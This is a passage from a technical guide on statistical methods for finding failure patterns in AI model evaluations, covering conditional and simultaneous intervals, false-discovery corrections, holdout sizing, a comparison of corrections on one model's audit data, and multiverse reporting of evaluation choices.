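An analyst who reports many slices and can tolerate a few wrong intervals can control the false coverage rate. Goeman and Solari describe Benjamini and Yekutieli's method, which builds each interval at level 1 − Rα/m, where R is the number of intervals reported and m the number of candidates. For the winning pair, the result depends on how many other slices appear in the report:

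| Slices reported | Level of each interval | Interval for the winning pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | −5.4 to 42.7 points |
| 20 | 99.95% | −1.2 to 38.5 points |
| 200 | 99.5% | 2.6 to 34.7 points |
| 2,036 | 95% | 7.5 to 29.8 points |

An analyst who reports only the winning pair gets the Bonferroni interval. Adding 199 weaker slices to the report would make the pair's interval exclude zero, although nothing about the pair would have changed. The guarantee would still hold because the extra intervals are mostly right and lower the share of wrong ones. Goeman and Solari point out that this encourages analysts to select as many candidates as possible.

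As with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the main results assume independence or a form of positive dependence, which overlapping slices may lack.

### Conditioning on having passed a cutoff

Conditional intervals answer a narrower question: given that the search reported this slice, which true gaps are compatible with the result? Suppose again that an analyst reports a slice only if its z passes 2.58, and the observed z is 3.0. Let θ be the true gap in standard errors. Before selection, z is approximately normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. After selection, only the part of that distribution above 2.58 remains, so the chance of a z of at least 3.0 is

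$$\frac{P(Z > 3.0 - \theta)}{P(Z > 2.58 - \theta)},$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. Statisticians call this a truncated normal distribution. The 95% interval consists of every θ for which this chance lies between 2.5% and 97.5%.

If a slice is unrelated to failure (θ = 0), the chance that its z is at least 3.0 is only 0.135%. Once z has passed 2.58, that chance rises to 0.00135/0.00494, or 27%, so zero belongs in the interval. The corrected interval runs from −5.9 to 4.8 standard errors, compared with 1.0 to 5.0 without the correction.

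If the analyst would also have reported a z below −2.58, both tails remain and the denominator becomes P(Z > 2.58 − θ) + P(Z < −2.58 − θ). The interval is then much shorter:

| Observed z | Uncorrected interval | Reports only z above 2.58 | Reports z above 2.58 or below −2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.6 to 4.6 | −182 to 1.9 | −0.6 to 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −5.9 to 4.8 | −0.4 to 4.8 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.0 to 6.0 | 1.0 to 6.0 |
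| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 2.8 to 7.0 | 2.8 to 7.0 |

Conditioning also corrects the winner's curse. A natural point estimate is the θ for which the observed z is the median of its conditional distribution. For a z of 3.0, this θ is about 1.6, so on a 100-task slice the estimated gap falls from 17 points to 9. Simultaneous intervals are still centred on the exaggerated estimate.

These intervals do not correct for the number of slices reported. If none of the 2,036 candidates mattered, about 20 would pass the two-sided cutoff, and on average one of those 20 would have a conditional interval that excluded zero. An analyst who wants to avoid even one such error also needs to correct for the length of the list.

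### Conditioning on being the winner

The hypothetical analyst reported whichever of the 2,036 candidates had the strongest z, rather than using a fixed cutoff. The reported z therefore had to be stronger than all the others, and the strongest of those determine the cutoff.

Suppose the runner-up has a z of 3.1, uncorrelated with the winner's, and no other rival matters. The winner would have lost if its z had been between −3.1 and 3.1. With an observed z of 3.3, the conditional interval runs from −0.4 to 4.8 standard errors, or about −2 to 27 points. The point estimate falls from 18.7 points to about 2 because the winner barely beat the runner-up, as usually happens in a search through noise.

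The calculation changes when the two slices overlap. If their z statistics have a correlation of 0.65, the runner-up's z would fall along with the winner's, by 0.65 for each point. The winner would have stayed ahead until its z dropped to

$$\frac{3.1 - 0.65 \times 3.3}{1 - 0.65} \approx 2.7,$$

so the cutoff on that side is 2.7 rather than 3.1. In a full search the analyst calculates such limits for every rival and uses the most restrictive.

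### Why intervals near the cutoff are so long

When a slice was reported only if its z exceeded 2.58, a z of 2.6 gave an interval reaching down to −182 standard errors. A slice with a strongly negative true gap would almost never pass that cutoff, but if it did, its z would land just above 2.58, so a z of 2.6 is typical of reported slices with such gaps. If the analyst also reports strong negative results, a slice with a true gap of −182 standard errors would nearly always be reported with a negative z, so a positive z is evidence against a gap that low.

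Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that the average length of the interval is infinite whenever selection cuts off the distribution on one side. If large values in both directions remain possible, the length has a fixed upper limit, which is about 7.0 standard errors for the two-sided cutoff of 2.58. A few enormous intervals can make the average infinite even if most are much shorter. In the infinite case, the length that one interval in 1,000 exceeds is about ten times the length that one in 100 exceeds.

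The analyst should therefore condition on as little as possible. In the winner example, conditioning on the direction of the gap as well as the winner's identity would move the lower limit from about −2 points to about −87, leaving the interval valid but useless.

### The lasso and regression trees

Lee and colleagues derived conditional intervals for the lasso. They showed that the lasso selects a particular set of features, with particular signs for their coefficients, exactly when the outcomes satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the analyst holds fixed the part of the data that is independent of a coefficient's estimate, the inequalities reduce to a lower and an upper limit on that estimate. The estimate then follows a normal distribution truncated at those limits, and the interval is computed as before. The same argument covers any selection rule that can be written as linear inequalities,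 including the choice of the strongest slice.

Conditioning on the selected features alone gives shorter intervals than conditioning on their signs too, but it requires working through every combination of signs. There are 32 combinations for five selected features and over a million for 20. Kivaranovic and Leeb found that intervals conditional on both the features and the signs always have infinite average length. Intervals conditional on the features alone have finite average length if the lasso selects just one feature, but in their simulations the average length was typically infinite unless the lasso selected almost all or almost none of the features.

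Lee and colleagues applied the method to a diabetes dataset, from which the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the uncorrected ones. Compared with the uncorrected intervals, those from half the data were about 1.4 times as wide, and PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide. The variable S3 was significant without a correction but not with any of the three corrections.

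Regression trees produce slices more directly. A tree splits the tasks on the feature that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again, so one branch might contain the multi-step tasks with a table. Neufeld, Gao and Witten adapted conditional inference to these trees. They vary the gap between two neighbouring branches while holding the rest of the data fixed, and find the values for which the tree would still have made the same splits. The truncated normal distribution is limited to those values, which form one or more ranges.

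Both versions assume normal outcomes, so they are approximate for pass/fail tasks and unreliable in small slices. Like data carving, they need a selection rule that the analyst writes down in advance and follows. If the analyst tunes the lasso's penalty on the same outcomes, prunes the tree until it looks sensible, or skips an implausible winner and reports the runner-up, the calculated limits no longer match how the slice was chosen. Simultaneous intervals remain valid in these cases, as long as the family includes everything the analyst might have reported.

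### Whether to condition at all

Goeman and Solari argue that analysts gain nothing by selecting candidates and then conditioning on the selection. A conditional procedure has an error rate of at most 5% for every possible selection, so its overall error rate is also at most 5%. That makes it a valid procedure for the full family, and the best full-family procedure is therefore at least as powerful. The same holds for intervals, since an analyst can give every unselected candidate an interval that contains all possible values.

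A full-family procedure is often strictly better than a conditional one, because the conditional procedure reserves a 5% error rate for every possible selection, even for selections that contain no false explanations, where it could not make an error.

Their example of testing a winner shows how conditioning on the selection can reduce power. When p-values are independent, a valid conditional test divides the winner's p-value by the runner-up's and compares the ratio with 0.05. If two real gaps have p-values of one in five million and one in a million, the ratio is 0.2 and the test does not reject, although either gap would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 2,036 candidates. In their simulations of 100 hypotheses, up to ten of them false, this test lost power as the number of real effects grew. An unconditional test of the same winner rejected its null hypothesis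 more often in every scenario.

This argument shows that a better full-family procedure exists, but the analyst still has to find it and carry it out. Goeman and Solari acknowledge that they have no general way to improve conditional methods. An analyst who cannot list the family cannot calculate a simultaneous interval for it.

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* argues for conditioning on selection because an answer must be valid given that the question was asked. In its example about unpublished results, several research groups each estimate a different effect, and only those whose z-score is above 1 or below −1 go on to test it. Among the true null hypotheses they test, the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 restores the 5% rate. Each group needs to know only the rule that led it to run the test, not how many other groups there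 were.

Simultaneous intervals don't guarantee coverage given selection. Suppose an analyst reports only slices that pass the Bonferroni correction, with z beyond 4.2. If a reported slice has no true gap, its simultaneous interval always excludes zero, so the interval's coverage given selection is 0%. A slice with no true gap will rarely pass, and the 95% guarantee allows for this, but a reader who sees only the reported slices may not find that reassuring.

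Conditioning can also give much narrower intervals when the effect is strong. With a two-sided cutoff of 2.58, a z of 5.0 gives a conditional interval of 2.8 to 7.0 standard errors, while the Bonferroni interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2. The comparison somewhat favors conditioning, because the Bonferroni interval also protects against errors elsewhere in the family.

An analyst can get shorter intervals by conditioning separately on each feature's own selection, rather than on the whole list of selected features. These intervals have the right coverage for each feature, but they can lose some of the protection that conditioning on the whole list gives. In an example that Goeman and Solari constructed with two highly correlated features, 90% intervals had a false coverage rate of 13%. When the lasso selected only one of the two features, that feature's interval contained the true value 39% of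 the time.

### Methods between the two

Some newer methods use information about the selection without conditioning on all of it. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) replaces the PoSI constant with one suited to a particular selection procedure. The procedure must be stable, meaning roughly that its choice does not depend too closely on the exact data. Analysts can often make a search stable by adding random noise to it. They then build intervals as if they had fixed the model in advance, but use a higher confidence level, which must rise as the search becomes less stable.

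Zrnic and Fithian's locally simultaneous inference corrects only for candidates that could plausibly have won. The analyst uses a small part of the 5% error budget to rule out the others, then computes simultaneous intervals for those that remain. This helps when a few candidates stand far above the rest. In the invented evaluation it would barely narrow the intervals compared with correcting for every candidate, because a top z of 3.3 among 2,036 candidates is well within the range of chance, and nearly any of them could have come first.

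Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey proposed a hybrid interval for winners that limits how long a conditional interval can become. The analyst sets aside part of the error budget, for example 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, for a simultaneous interval. The conditional calculation then assumes that the true gap lies inside the simultaneous interval, so the hybrid interval cannot extend beyond it. For the winning pair, the simultaneous interval reaches 4.7 standard errors either side of the estimate. The lower limit of the hybrid interval therefore cannot fall below about −8 points, even if the analyst also conditions on the direction of the gap, which gave a lower limit of −87 without the hybrid. In exchange, the 95% coverage holds only on average over everything the search might have selected, not separately for each possible winner.

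## Comparing the corrections on the same evaluation data, and choosing one

Invented numbers can illustrate the drawbacks of each correction, but we need a real model's answers to see whether the choice of correction changes what an analyst reports. Repantis and colleagues applied several corrections to the same answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 while testing their own procedure, JANUS.

### Three audits of one model

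The audit tested the model on three sets of questions. The controlled set is the 160 code-finding questions, half of which need a long chain of lookups. MuSiQue is a public benchmark of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The third set includes only the 115 of LongBench v2's 503 questions that met the audit's limits on length and format, so the results may not apply to very long documents.

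| Audit | Questions | Failed | Candidates | Search part / holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 160 | 58 | 10 | 80 / 80 |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 66 | 7 | 75 / 75 |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 59 | 41 | 55 / 60 |

The controlled candidates are five yes/no features and five combinations of them. The benchmark candidates come from each question's metadata, such as its length or the number of distracting paragraphs.

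JANUS screens the candidates on the search part by comparing them with the shuffled decoys described in the section on knockoffs. For any threshold, let R be the number of candidates with a gap at least that large, D the number of decoys that also reach it, L the number of candidates and K the number of decoys. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}.$$

JANUS uses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It then checks the selected candidates on the holdout. It confirms a candidate if the holdout gap has the same direction and is at least 10 points, with enough tasks on both sides of the comparison.

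Repantis and colleagues applied the other corrections to the same candidates, split and holdout check. Each cell gives the number of candidates selected, then the number confirmed:

| Rule used on the search part | Controlled | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected test, p ≤ 0.05 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
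| Maximum test at 5% | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average count over shuffled outcomes, 10% | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Decoy screen (JANUS), 10% | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No rule selected any candidates on the public benchmarks, so the methods differ only on the controlled audit. Much of the difference there comes from the rules targeting different error rates. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected more candidates than the uncorrected test because, with six of ten candidates selected, its threshold is 0.06, which is higher than the uncorrected test's.

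The maximum test selected one more candidate than Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, although it is designed to give a stricter guarantee. This is probably because Repantis and colleagues did not divide the gaps by their standard errors, which favours small slices. The extra candidate combines a long chain, an indirect question and misleading rows, and covers only 20 of the 160 questions. Its gap of 44 points in the search part passed the maximum test, but its uncorrected p-value was above 0.015.

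Five of the six candidates that JANUS confirmed involve long chains, so they amount to one explanation. The sixth is that the model failed less often when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables (22.5% against 50%). The three largest gaps all shrank on the holdout, from 67, 55 and 44 points to 48, 42 and 34, while the three smallest grew.

The LongBench gap that shrank from 36 points to 5 comes from a separate run with 34 candidates and a different split. The slice consisted of questions with a high density of entity phrases, such as names. Its uncorrected p-value was 0.008, but the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for all 34 candidates raised it to 0.28 and would have rejected this candidate without a holdout.

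### False reports and missed gaps

To see how often the methods report something false, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the failures within each part of the data, which removes any real pattern, and reran the procedures 50,000 times:

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%: selected any | Confirmed any | Decoy screen: selected any | Confirmed any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
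| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The decoy screen did worst on LongBench because it had only 100 decoys for 41 candidates. If none of the candidates mattered and all 141 gaps were independent and equally variable, a real candidate would have the largest gap 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. The screen would select that candidate because no decoy would exceed it, making the estimated share of false findings zero. Adding one to the number of decoys that exceed the candidate's gap, as permutation p-values do, would prevent this, since at least five candidates would then have to pass together. Using more decoys also helps. In a paired experiment, the rate of false selections fell from 22.6% with 100 decoys to 9.8% with 1,000.

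They measured power by simulating audits of the same sizes in which one feature, present in half the tasks, raised the failure rate from 40% by a set amount. The table gives the share of simulations in which JANUS confirmed that feature:

| Audit size | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
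| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

An audit the size of the LongBench one would therefore confirm a real 15-point gap 3.8% of the time, and would confirm something false 8.5% of the time when no pattern exists. These figures come from different simulations, but they suggest that such an audit would provide little evidence about moderate gaps, whether or not it confirmed a finding.

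The study is too limited to rank the corrections. It covers one model and fewer than 450 questions, and the only audit with findings has one planted cause that is large enough for every method to detect. Nobody knows which benchmark candidates are real, so the empty results could be correct or misses. The power simulation used independent features that each covered half the tasks, whereas a real search involves small, overlapping slices. Repantis and colleagues did not test knockoffs or post-selection intervals, and they do not claim that JANUS is better than Benjamini–Hochberg. They repeated the analysis with 200 random splits of the same answers, and the long-chain feature passed in all of them, while the weakest of the six passed in 132. These repeats measure how sensitive the results are to the split, but they do not replicate the results on new questions.

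### Other head-to-head comparisons

The closest comparison to a search through slices comes from data mining. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, searched for combinations of attributes that predict a class label, which is the same problem with "failed" as the label. They compared direct corrections (Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg), permutation and a holdout. All three controlled false positives. Permutation had the most power but took far more computation, and the direct corrections had more power than the holdout.

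Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of tests by keeping only one combination for each distinct set of records. If every task with a table also has a title, "table" and "table with title" mark the same tasks and need only one test. This reduction is valid because it does not depend on the outcomes.

Meinshausen and colleagues found in simulations that permutation's gain over Bonferroni can be very large under strong dependence. The gain was small in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a study of AI evaluation data where the candidates were differences between pairs of models. On real pass/fail results with 10 to 100 tasks, the average power to detect the best model was 12.0% with Bonferroni, 13.4% with Holm and 14.3% with Romano and Wolf's step-down method. With ten tasks, Romano and Wolf's method had a familywise error rate of 7.8% instead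 of 5%. Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more tasks.

Skipping the correction matters much more than choosing the wrong one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing the six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference 19.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% using the Bonferroni correction.

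Comparisons of sample splitting with Bonferroni give mixed results. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) tests many outcomes while allowing for hidden differences between the groups. Without this allowance, an ordinary split had less power than Bonferroni. Splitting did better when the allowance was large, and its power depended considerably on the fraction of data used for the search. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) simulated trials in which a treatment helps only some patients, and used the data to choose the subgroup. A method that conditions on that choice outperformed both splitting and Bonferroni.

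### How many tasks a holdout needs

Repantis and colleagues give a formula for planning a holdout. Let π be the share of holdout tasks inside the slice, p<sub>0</sub> the failure rate outside it, δ the true gap and c the smallest observed gap that counts as confirmation. For independent tasks, the number needed is roughly

$$n \gtrsim \frac{z^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right],$$

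where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of confirmation. The term in brackets, divided by n, is the variance of the observed gap.

For the winning pair in the invented evaluation, π is 0.25, p<sub>0</sub> is 0.353 and δ is 0.187. The bracket is 1.30, and with c = 0.10 the formula gives about 120 tasks. This is too optimistic because the analyst selected the 18.7-point gap for being large. If the true gap is 15 points, the check needs about 370 tasks, and at 12 points it needs about 2,300. At exactly 10 points, about half of holdouts would fail the check, however many tasks they contained.

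The 10-point check is also not a significance test. With 120 holdout tasks, a slice of this size that is unrelated to failure would still show a gap of at least 10 points in the expected direction about one time in six. To plan for a test instead, the analyst drops c and replaces z² with (z<sub>α</sub> + 0.84)². Here z<sub>α</sub> is the test's cutoff, which is 1.96 for one candidate and 2.58 for five:

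| True gap | 10-point check | Test of one candidate | Test of five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7 points | 120 tasks | 290 tasks | 440 tasks |
| 15 points | 370 tasks | 460 tasks | 680 tasks |
| 12 points | 2,300 tasks | 710 tasks | 1,060 tasks |
| 10 points | Never reaches 80% | 1,030 tasks | 1,530 tasks |

The table assumes an overall failure rate of 40%. It covers only the holdout, so the search must also have picked out the slice.

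If the tasks already exist, the analyst can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time. For a 200-task holdout and five candidates, it is about 27 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the variance from a pilot and adding a margin. It also cites an example from Miller in which sampling more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

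Clustering raises these numbers. In the earlier example with four tasks per document, it makes the variance of the gap about 2.7 times as large, so the number of tasks needed rises from 680 to about 1,800. Small slices also require more tasks. If the slice contains 5% of randomly drawn tasks, testing five candidates with a 15-point gap takes about 2,700 tasks. A team that writes fresh tasks can put half of them inside the slice, which cuts this to about 500. It can also write each task in two versions that differ only in the feature. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for hidden biases in language models' decisions, compared 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs at its final stage. It detected differences of 1.5 to 6.0 points after a Bonferroni correction, typically for 30 to 190 concepts per model.

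The precision of a failure rate depends on how many tasks it is calculated from, which can be far fewer than the slice contains. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a classifier that flags harmful TikTok clips. It wrongly flagged safe clips 8 points more often when their language was unidentified than when it was English. But only 12 of the 74 clips in the unidentified group were safe, and the gap, two errors in 12 against four in 46, was not significant. They did find a significant difference earlier in the process, where all the clips could be used, because a fixed limit on text length cut off more of the Vietnamese clips' text than of the English clips'.

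Many audits include groups with too few people to detect the gaps they look for. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point difference in error rates with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group. All 78 of its groups were smaller, and the median group had 308 patients. Combining attributes makes groups smaller still. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum et al., 2024) shows that six attributes relevant to discrimination in Europe can define 2,592 groups.

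An analyst can decide before running the model what to do with such groups. In *Qistas* (2026), a fairness protocol for language models, the analysis code labels any slice with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts "insufficient sample" and reports only an interval for it. *Qistas* also increased one set of prompts from 30 pairs to 50 during planning, because 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant one-sidedness.

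### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so the analyst should first decide which claim to make.

| Method | Question it answers | Error rate it controls | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm or Bonferroni | Which candidates are related to failure? | Familywise | Valid p-values and a complete count of candidates |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Which candidates are worth following up? | False discovery rate | Valid p-values that are independent or positively dependent |
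| Maximum test | Which candidates beat the best that chance would produce? | Familywise | Exchangeable outcomes and a search that a computer can rerun |
| Holdout | Do a few chosen candidates hold up on unused tasks? | Whichever one the analyst applies to the holdout tests | Holdout outcomes that are independent of the search |
| Knockoffs | Which features add something to the others? | False discovery rate | A known distribution of the features, or a linear model with normal noise |
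| Simultaneous intervals | How large is the gap in any slice the analyst might report? | Chance that any interval in the family is wrong | A complete family and accurate standard errors |
| Conditional intervals | How large is the gap, given that the search reported this slice? | Chance that the interval is wrong when the slice is reported | A fixed selection rule and approximately normal estimates |

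The methods also fail in different ways. Nobody has counted how often analysts make each mistake, so the last column lists the easiest ones to make:

| Method | Overlapping slices | Small samples | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm or Bonferroni | Valid, but stricter than necessary | Valid with exact p-values, but with little power | Counting only the candidates in the write-up |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | No general guarantee, and one cause can fill the list | Valid with exact p-values if the dependence condition holds | Applying the error rate of the whole list to its top item |
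| Maximum test | Uses the overlap to lower the cutoff | Tiny slices can raise the cutoff for every candidate | Shuffling the outcomes without rerunning the whole search |
| Holdout | Valid, with a correction for the candidates carried forward | Loses the most power, because the search uses up tasks | Going back to the same holdout after a failure |
| Knockoffs | Cannot test a slice alongside the features that define it | Select nothing unless the list is long enough | Using shuffled labels as if they were knockoffs |
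| Simultaneous intervals | Valid, and slightly narrower if they use the overlap | Wide, and bootstrap versions can be too narrow | Leaving out slices that the analyst might have reported |
| Conditional intervals | Need the correlations between slices | Unreliable, and sometimes extremely long | Using them after a search that followed no fixed rule |

For a short list of candidates named in advance, Holm's procedure with exact p-values is usually enough. It uses every task and needs no simulation. Splitting the data would waste tasks, since the analyst already knows what to test.

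When the search covers thousands of combinations from a fixed list, the maximum test, run on exact p-values, is the best default for naming a single explanation. A team that only wants leads can use Benjamini–Hochberg and write new tasks for each slice the procedure selects. Either way, it helps to decide in advance which comparisons are meaningful. Sutariya and Petersen avoid comparing every pair of subgroups because so many tests would make it hard to detect even large differences.

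An informal search, or one in which a language model reads failures and proposes explanations, needs a holdout that neither the analyst nor the model has seen. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) offers an alternative that does not fix the split beforehand. The analyst starts with all the tasks and repeatedly trims the slice, looking only at the outcomes of tasks already trimmed away. The remaining tasks still behave like a fresh sample from the slice, so the analyst can test whether the slice's failure rate exceeds a chosen level, such as 40%, using part of the 5% error budget on each test. Any algorithm can suggest the next cut, and for pass/fail outcomes the guarantee is exact if the tasks are independent. In simulations, the method found substantially better subgroups than existing methods with similar guarantees, including splitting. However, it does not test the gap between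 the slice and the other tasks, and using a language model that had read all the failures would invalidate it.

Correlation between features matters mainly when the analyst wants to know which features contribute to failure with the others held fixed. With one or two background variables, such as length, shuffling within strata is the simplest solution. With a dozen features, the conditional randomisation test followed by Holm's procedure avoids the minimum list length that knockoffs require. Knockoffs suit evaluations with dozens or hundreds of features, several real effects and plenty of unlabelled tasks from which to estimate the features' distribution. The analyst should report near-duplicate features as one.

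When a decision depends on the size of the gap, fresh tasks give the most useful estimate. If no more tasks are available, simultaneous intervals are the safer choice. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) points out that methods designed for one formal selection procedure do not help analysts who also select in other ways. Conditional intervals are appropriate when a program applied a fixed cutoff and nobody intervened. For the invented pair, about 340 new tasks, half of them multi-step problems with a table, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap. The ordinary 95% interval would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate.

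## Multiverse reporting: repeating the search under other defensible choices

The corrections described so far treat the record of which tasks the model failed as fixed. But that record depends on earlier choices, such as the prompt, the rule or judge that graded the answers, and which tasks were included. Another analyst could have made different defensible choices and found a different winning slice. Correcting for 2,036 candidates does not account for this, because all of them were tested against the same outcomes.

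Suppose that 24 of the 160 failures in the invented evaluation are answers that the scoring script could not read, mostly because the model reached its output limit before giving a final answer. Twenty of them are in the winning slice, multi-step tasks with a table. The analyst counted them as failures, but someone who wants to measure reasoning might leave them out. The script also requires an exact match. A looser rule that accepts "0.5" for "1/2" would turn 16 other failures into successes, six of them in the slice.

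| Unreadable answers | Scoring rule | Failures in the slice | Failures elsewhere | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Exact match | 54 of 100 | 106 of 300 | 18.7 points | 3.3 |
| Count as failures | Accepts equivalents | 48 of 100 | 96 of 300 | 16.0 points | 2.9 |
| Left out | Exact match | 34 of 80 | 102 of 296 | 8.0 points | 1.3 |
| Left out | Accepts equivalents | 28 of 80 | 92 of 296 | 3.9 points | 0.7 |

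The scoring rule changes the gap by three or four points, and the treatment of unreadable answers changes it by 11 or 12. Much of the gap may therefore come from answers cut off by the output limit, which a developer could fix by raising the limit. If the analyst repeated the whole search without those answers, it would almost certainly select a different slice.

### How to build a multiverse

Each row of the table is a specification, meaning one complete set of analysis choices. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, in which the analyst runs and reports every defensible specification instead of one. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson later developed the specification curve (2020), which displays the results in order of size. For a search through slices, the procedure is:

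1. Before looking at the results, list the choices and the options for each, with a reason for every option.
2. Combine the options and drop the combinations that are incoherent or that answer a different question.
3. Run the whole search under each remaining specification. Record the winning slice and the gap for the slice in the headline.
4. Sort the specifications by that gap and plot them with their confidence intervals. Below the plot, mark which options each one used.
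5. Compare specifications that differ in only one choice, to see which choices move the result.

Changes to the scoring rule or the exclusions can reuse the model's stored answers, whereas a new prompt or model requires new runs.

The second step takes the most judgement. The multiverse should exclude any scoring rule that the analyst knows to be unreliable, because it widens the range of results without representing a reasonable disagreement. Gaps with and without length held fixed should be in separate multiverses, since they test different null hypotheses. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites the criticism that most published multiverses do not justify their options.

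Alternative cutoffs for a feature can be part of the multiverse instead of the family of candidates. If an analyst fixes one cutoff for step count in advance and reports four others alongside it, the result for the fixed cutoff needs no further correction.

### A safety evaluation scored many ways

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied specification curves to AI safety scores. It tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. The analysis used 60,112 answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one and combines the answers. The share of safe answers was 7.3 percentage points lower with map-reduce than with direct questions.

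The study plan listed 29 analysis choices, which would make over 500 million specifications even with only two options each. Gringras's main curve had 18 specifications, from varying three choices: which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three) and whether unreadable answers counted as unsafe (two). An exploratory curve varied nine choices and had 384 specifications, although the plan had called for 1,000 to 2,000.

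Map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe answer in all 18 specifications of the main curve, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 would mean no difference. The reduction was also significant in 233 of the 256 specifications in the exploratory curve that included map-reduce. Results were less stable for a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. This scaffold significantly reduced safe answers, by 0.8 points, in the main analysis, but it significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve.

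The main curve did not vary the method for detecting refusals, so it could not show how much some results depended on that choice. An earlier version of the study used a keyword rule instead of the LLM judge named in the plan, and the two methods agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35). Gringras compared five exploratory findings under both and concluded that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One measure of agreement fell 28.6 points under the keyword rule but did not change under the judge. For DeepSeek V3.2, another measure fell 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose 3.6 points under the judge.

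Which model came out ahead also changed with the question format. In a separate experiment with 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion more often than Claude Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice versions (57.1% against 42.1%), but less often on open-ended versions (60.0% against 75.0%). A script marked the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge marked the open-ended ones, so the reversal could come from the format, the scoring or both.

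### A judge that disagrees with itself

A difference between two specifications may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured both on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where an LLM judge compares two models' answers to the same prompts. Yorke kept the 500 prompts and both sets of answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Three choices gave eight specifications: whether to tell the judge to prioritise accuracy, whether to have it reason before giving a verdict, and whether to describe the task as coding assistance. GPT-4.1 judged at least twice under each specification, at temperature zero, which is meant to minimise randomness.

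The table compares three of the setups with the default. The last column subtracts the average disagreement between unchanged reruns of the two setups being compared.

| Change to the judge | Change in average score (0–100 scale) | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same setup run again) | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Adds a coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
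| Puts accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Gives the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Rerunning the evaluation with the same setup hardly moved the average because changes on individual prompts mostly cancelled out. Only 131 of 496 prompts had the same outcome (win, tie or loss) in all 17 runs. Close calls were the least stable. Of the prompts the judge had scored as ties in a separate run, 43.4% changed outcome on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest preferences.

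This kind of noise affects a search through slices more than a leaderboard, because the search relies on individual outcomes. Suppose an LLM judge marks the invented tasks, and two runs of the judge disagree on 21% of them. If each run makes random errors at the same rate on every task, that rate is about 12%, and the errors would shrink a true gap of 18.7 points to about 14, making it harder to find. If the judge's errors are more common on tasks with tables, they can also create a gap.

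Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance, running each one twice, and reporting how much the average and the individual outcomes change. An analyst who searches over slices should also report how often the winning slice changes between runs of the same setup.

### Why agreement across specifications does not control errors

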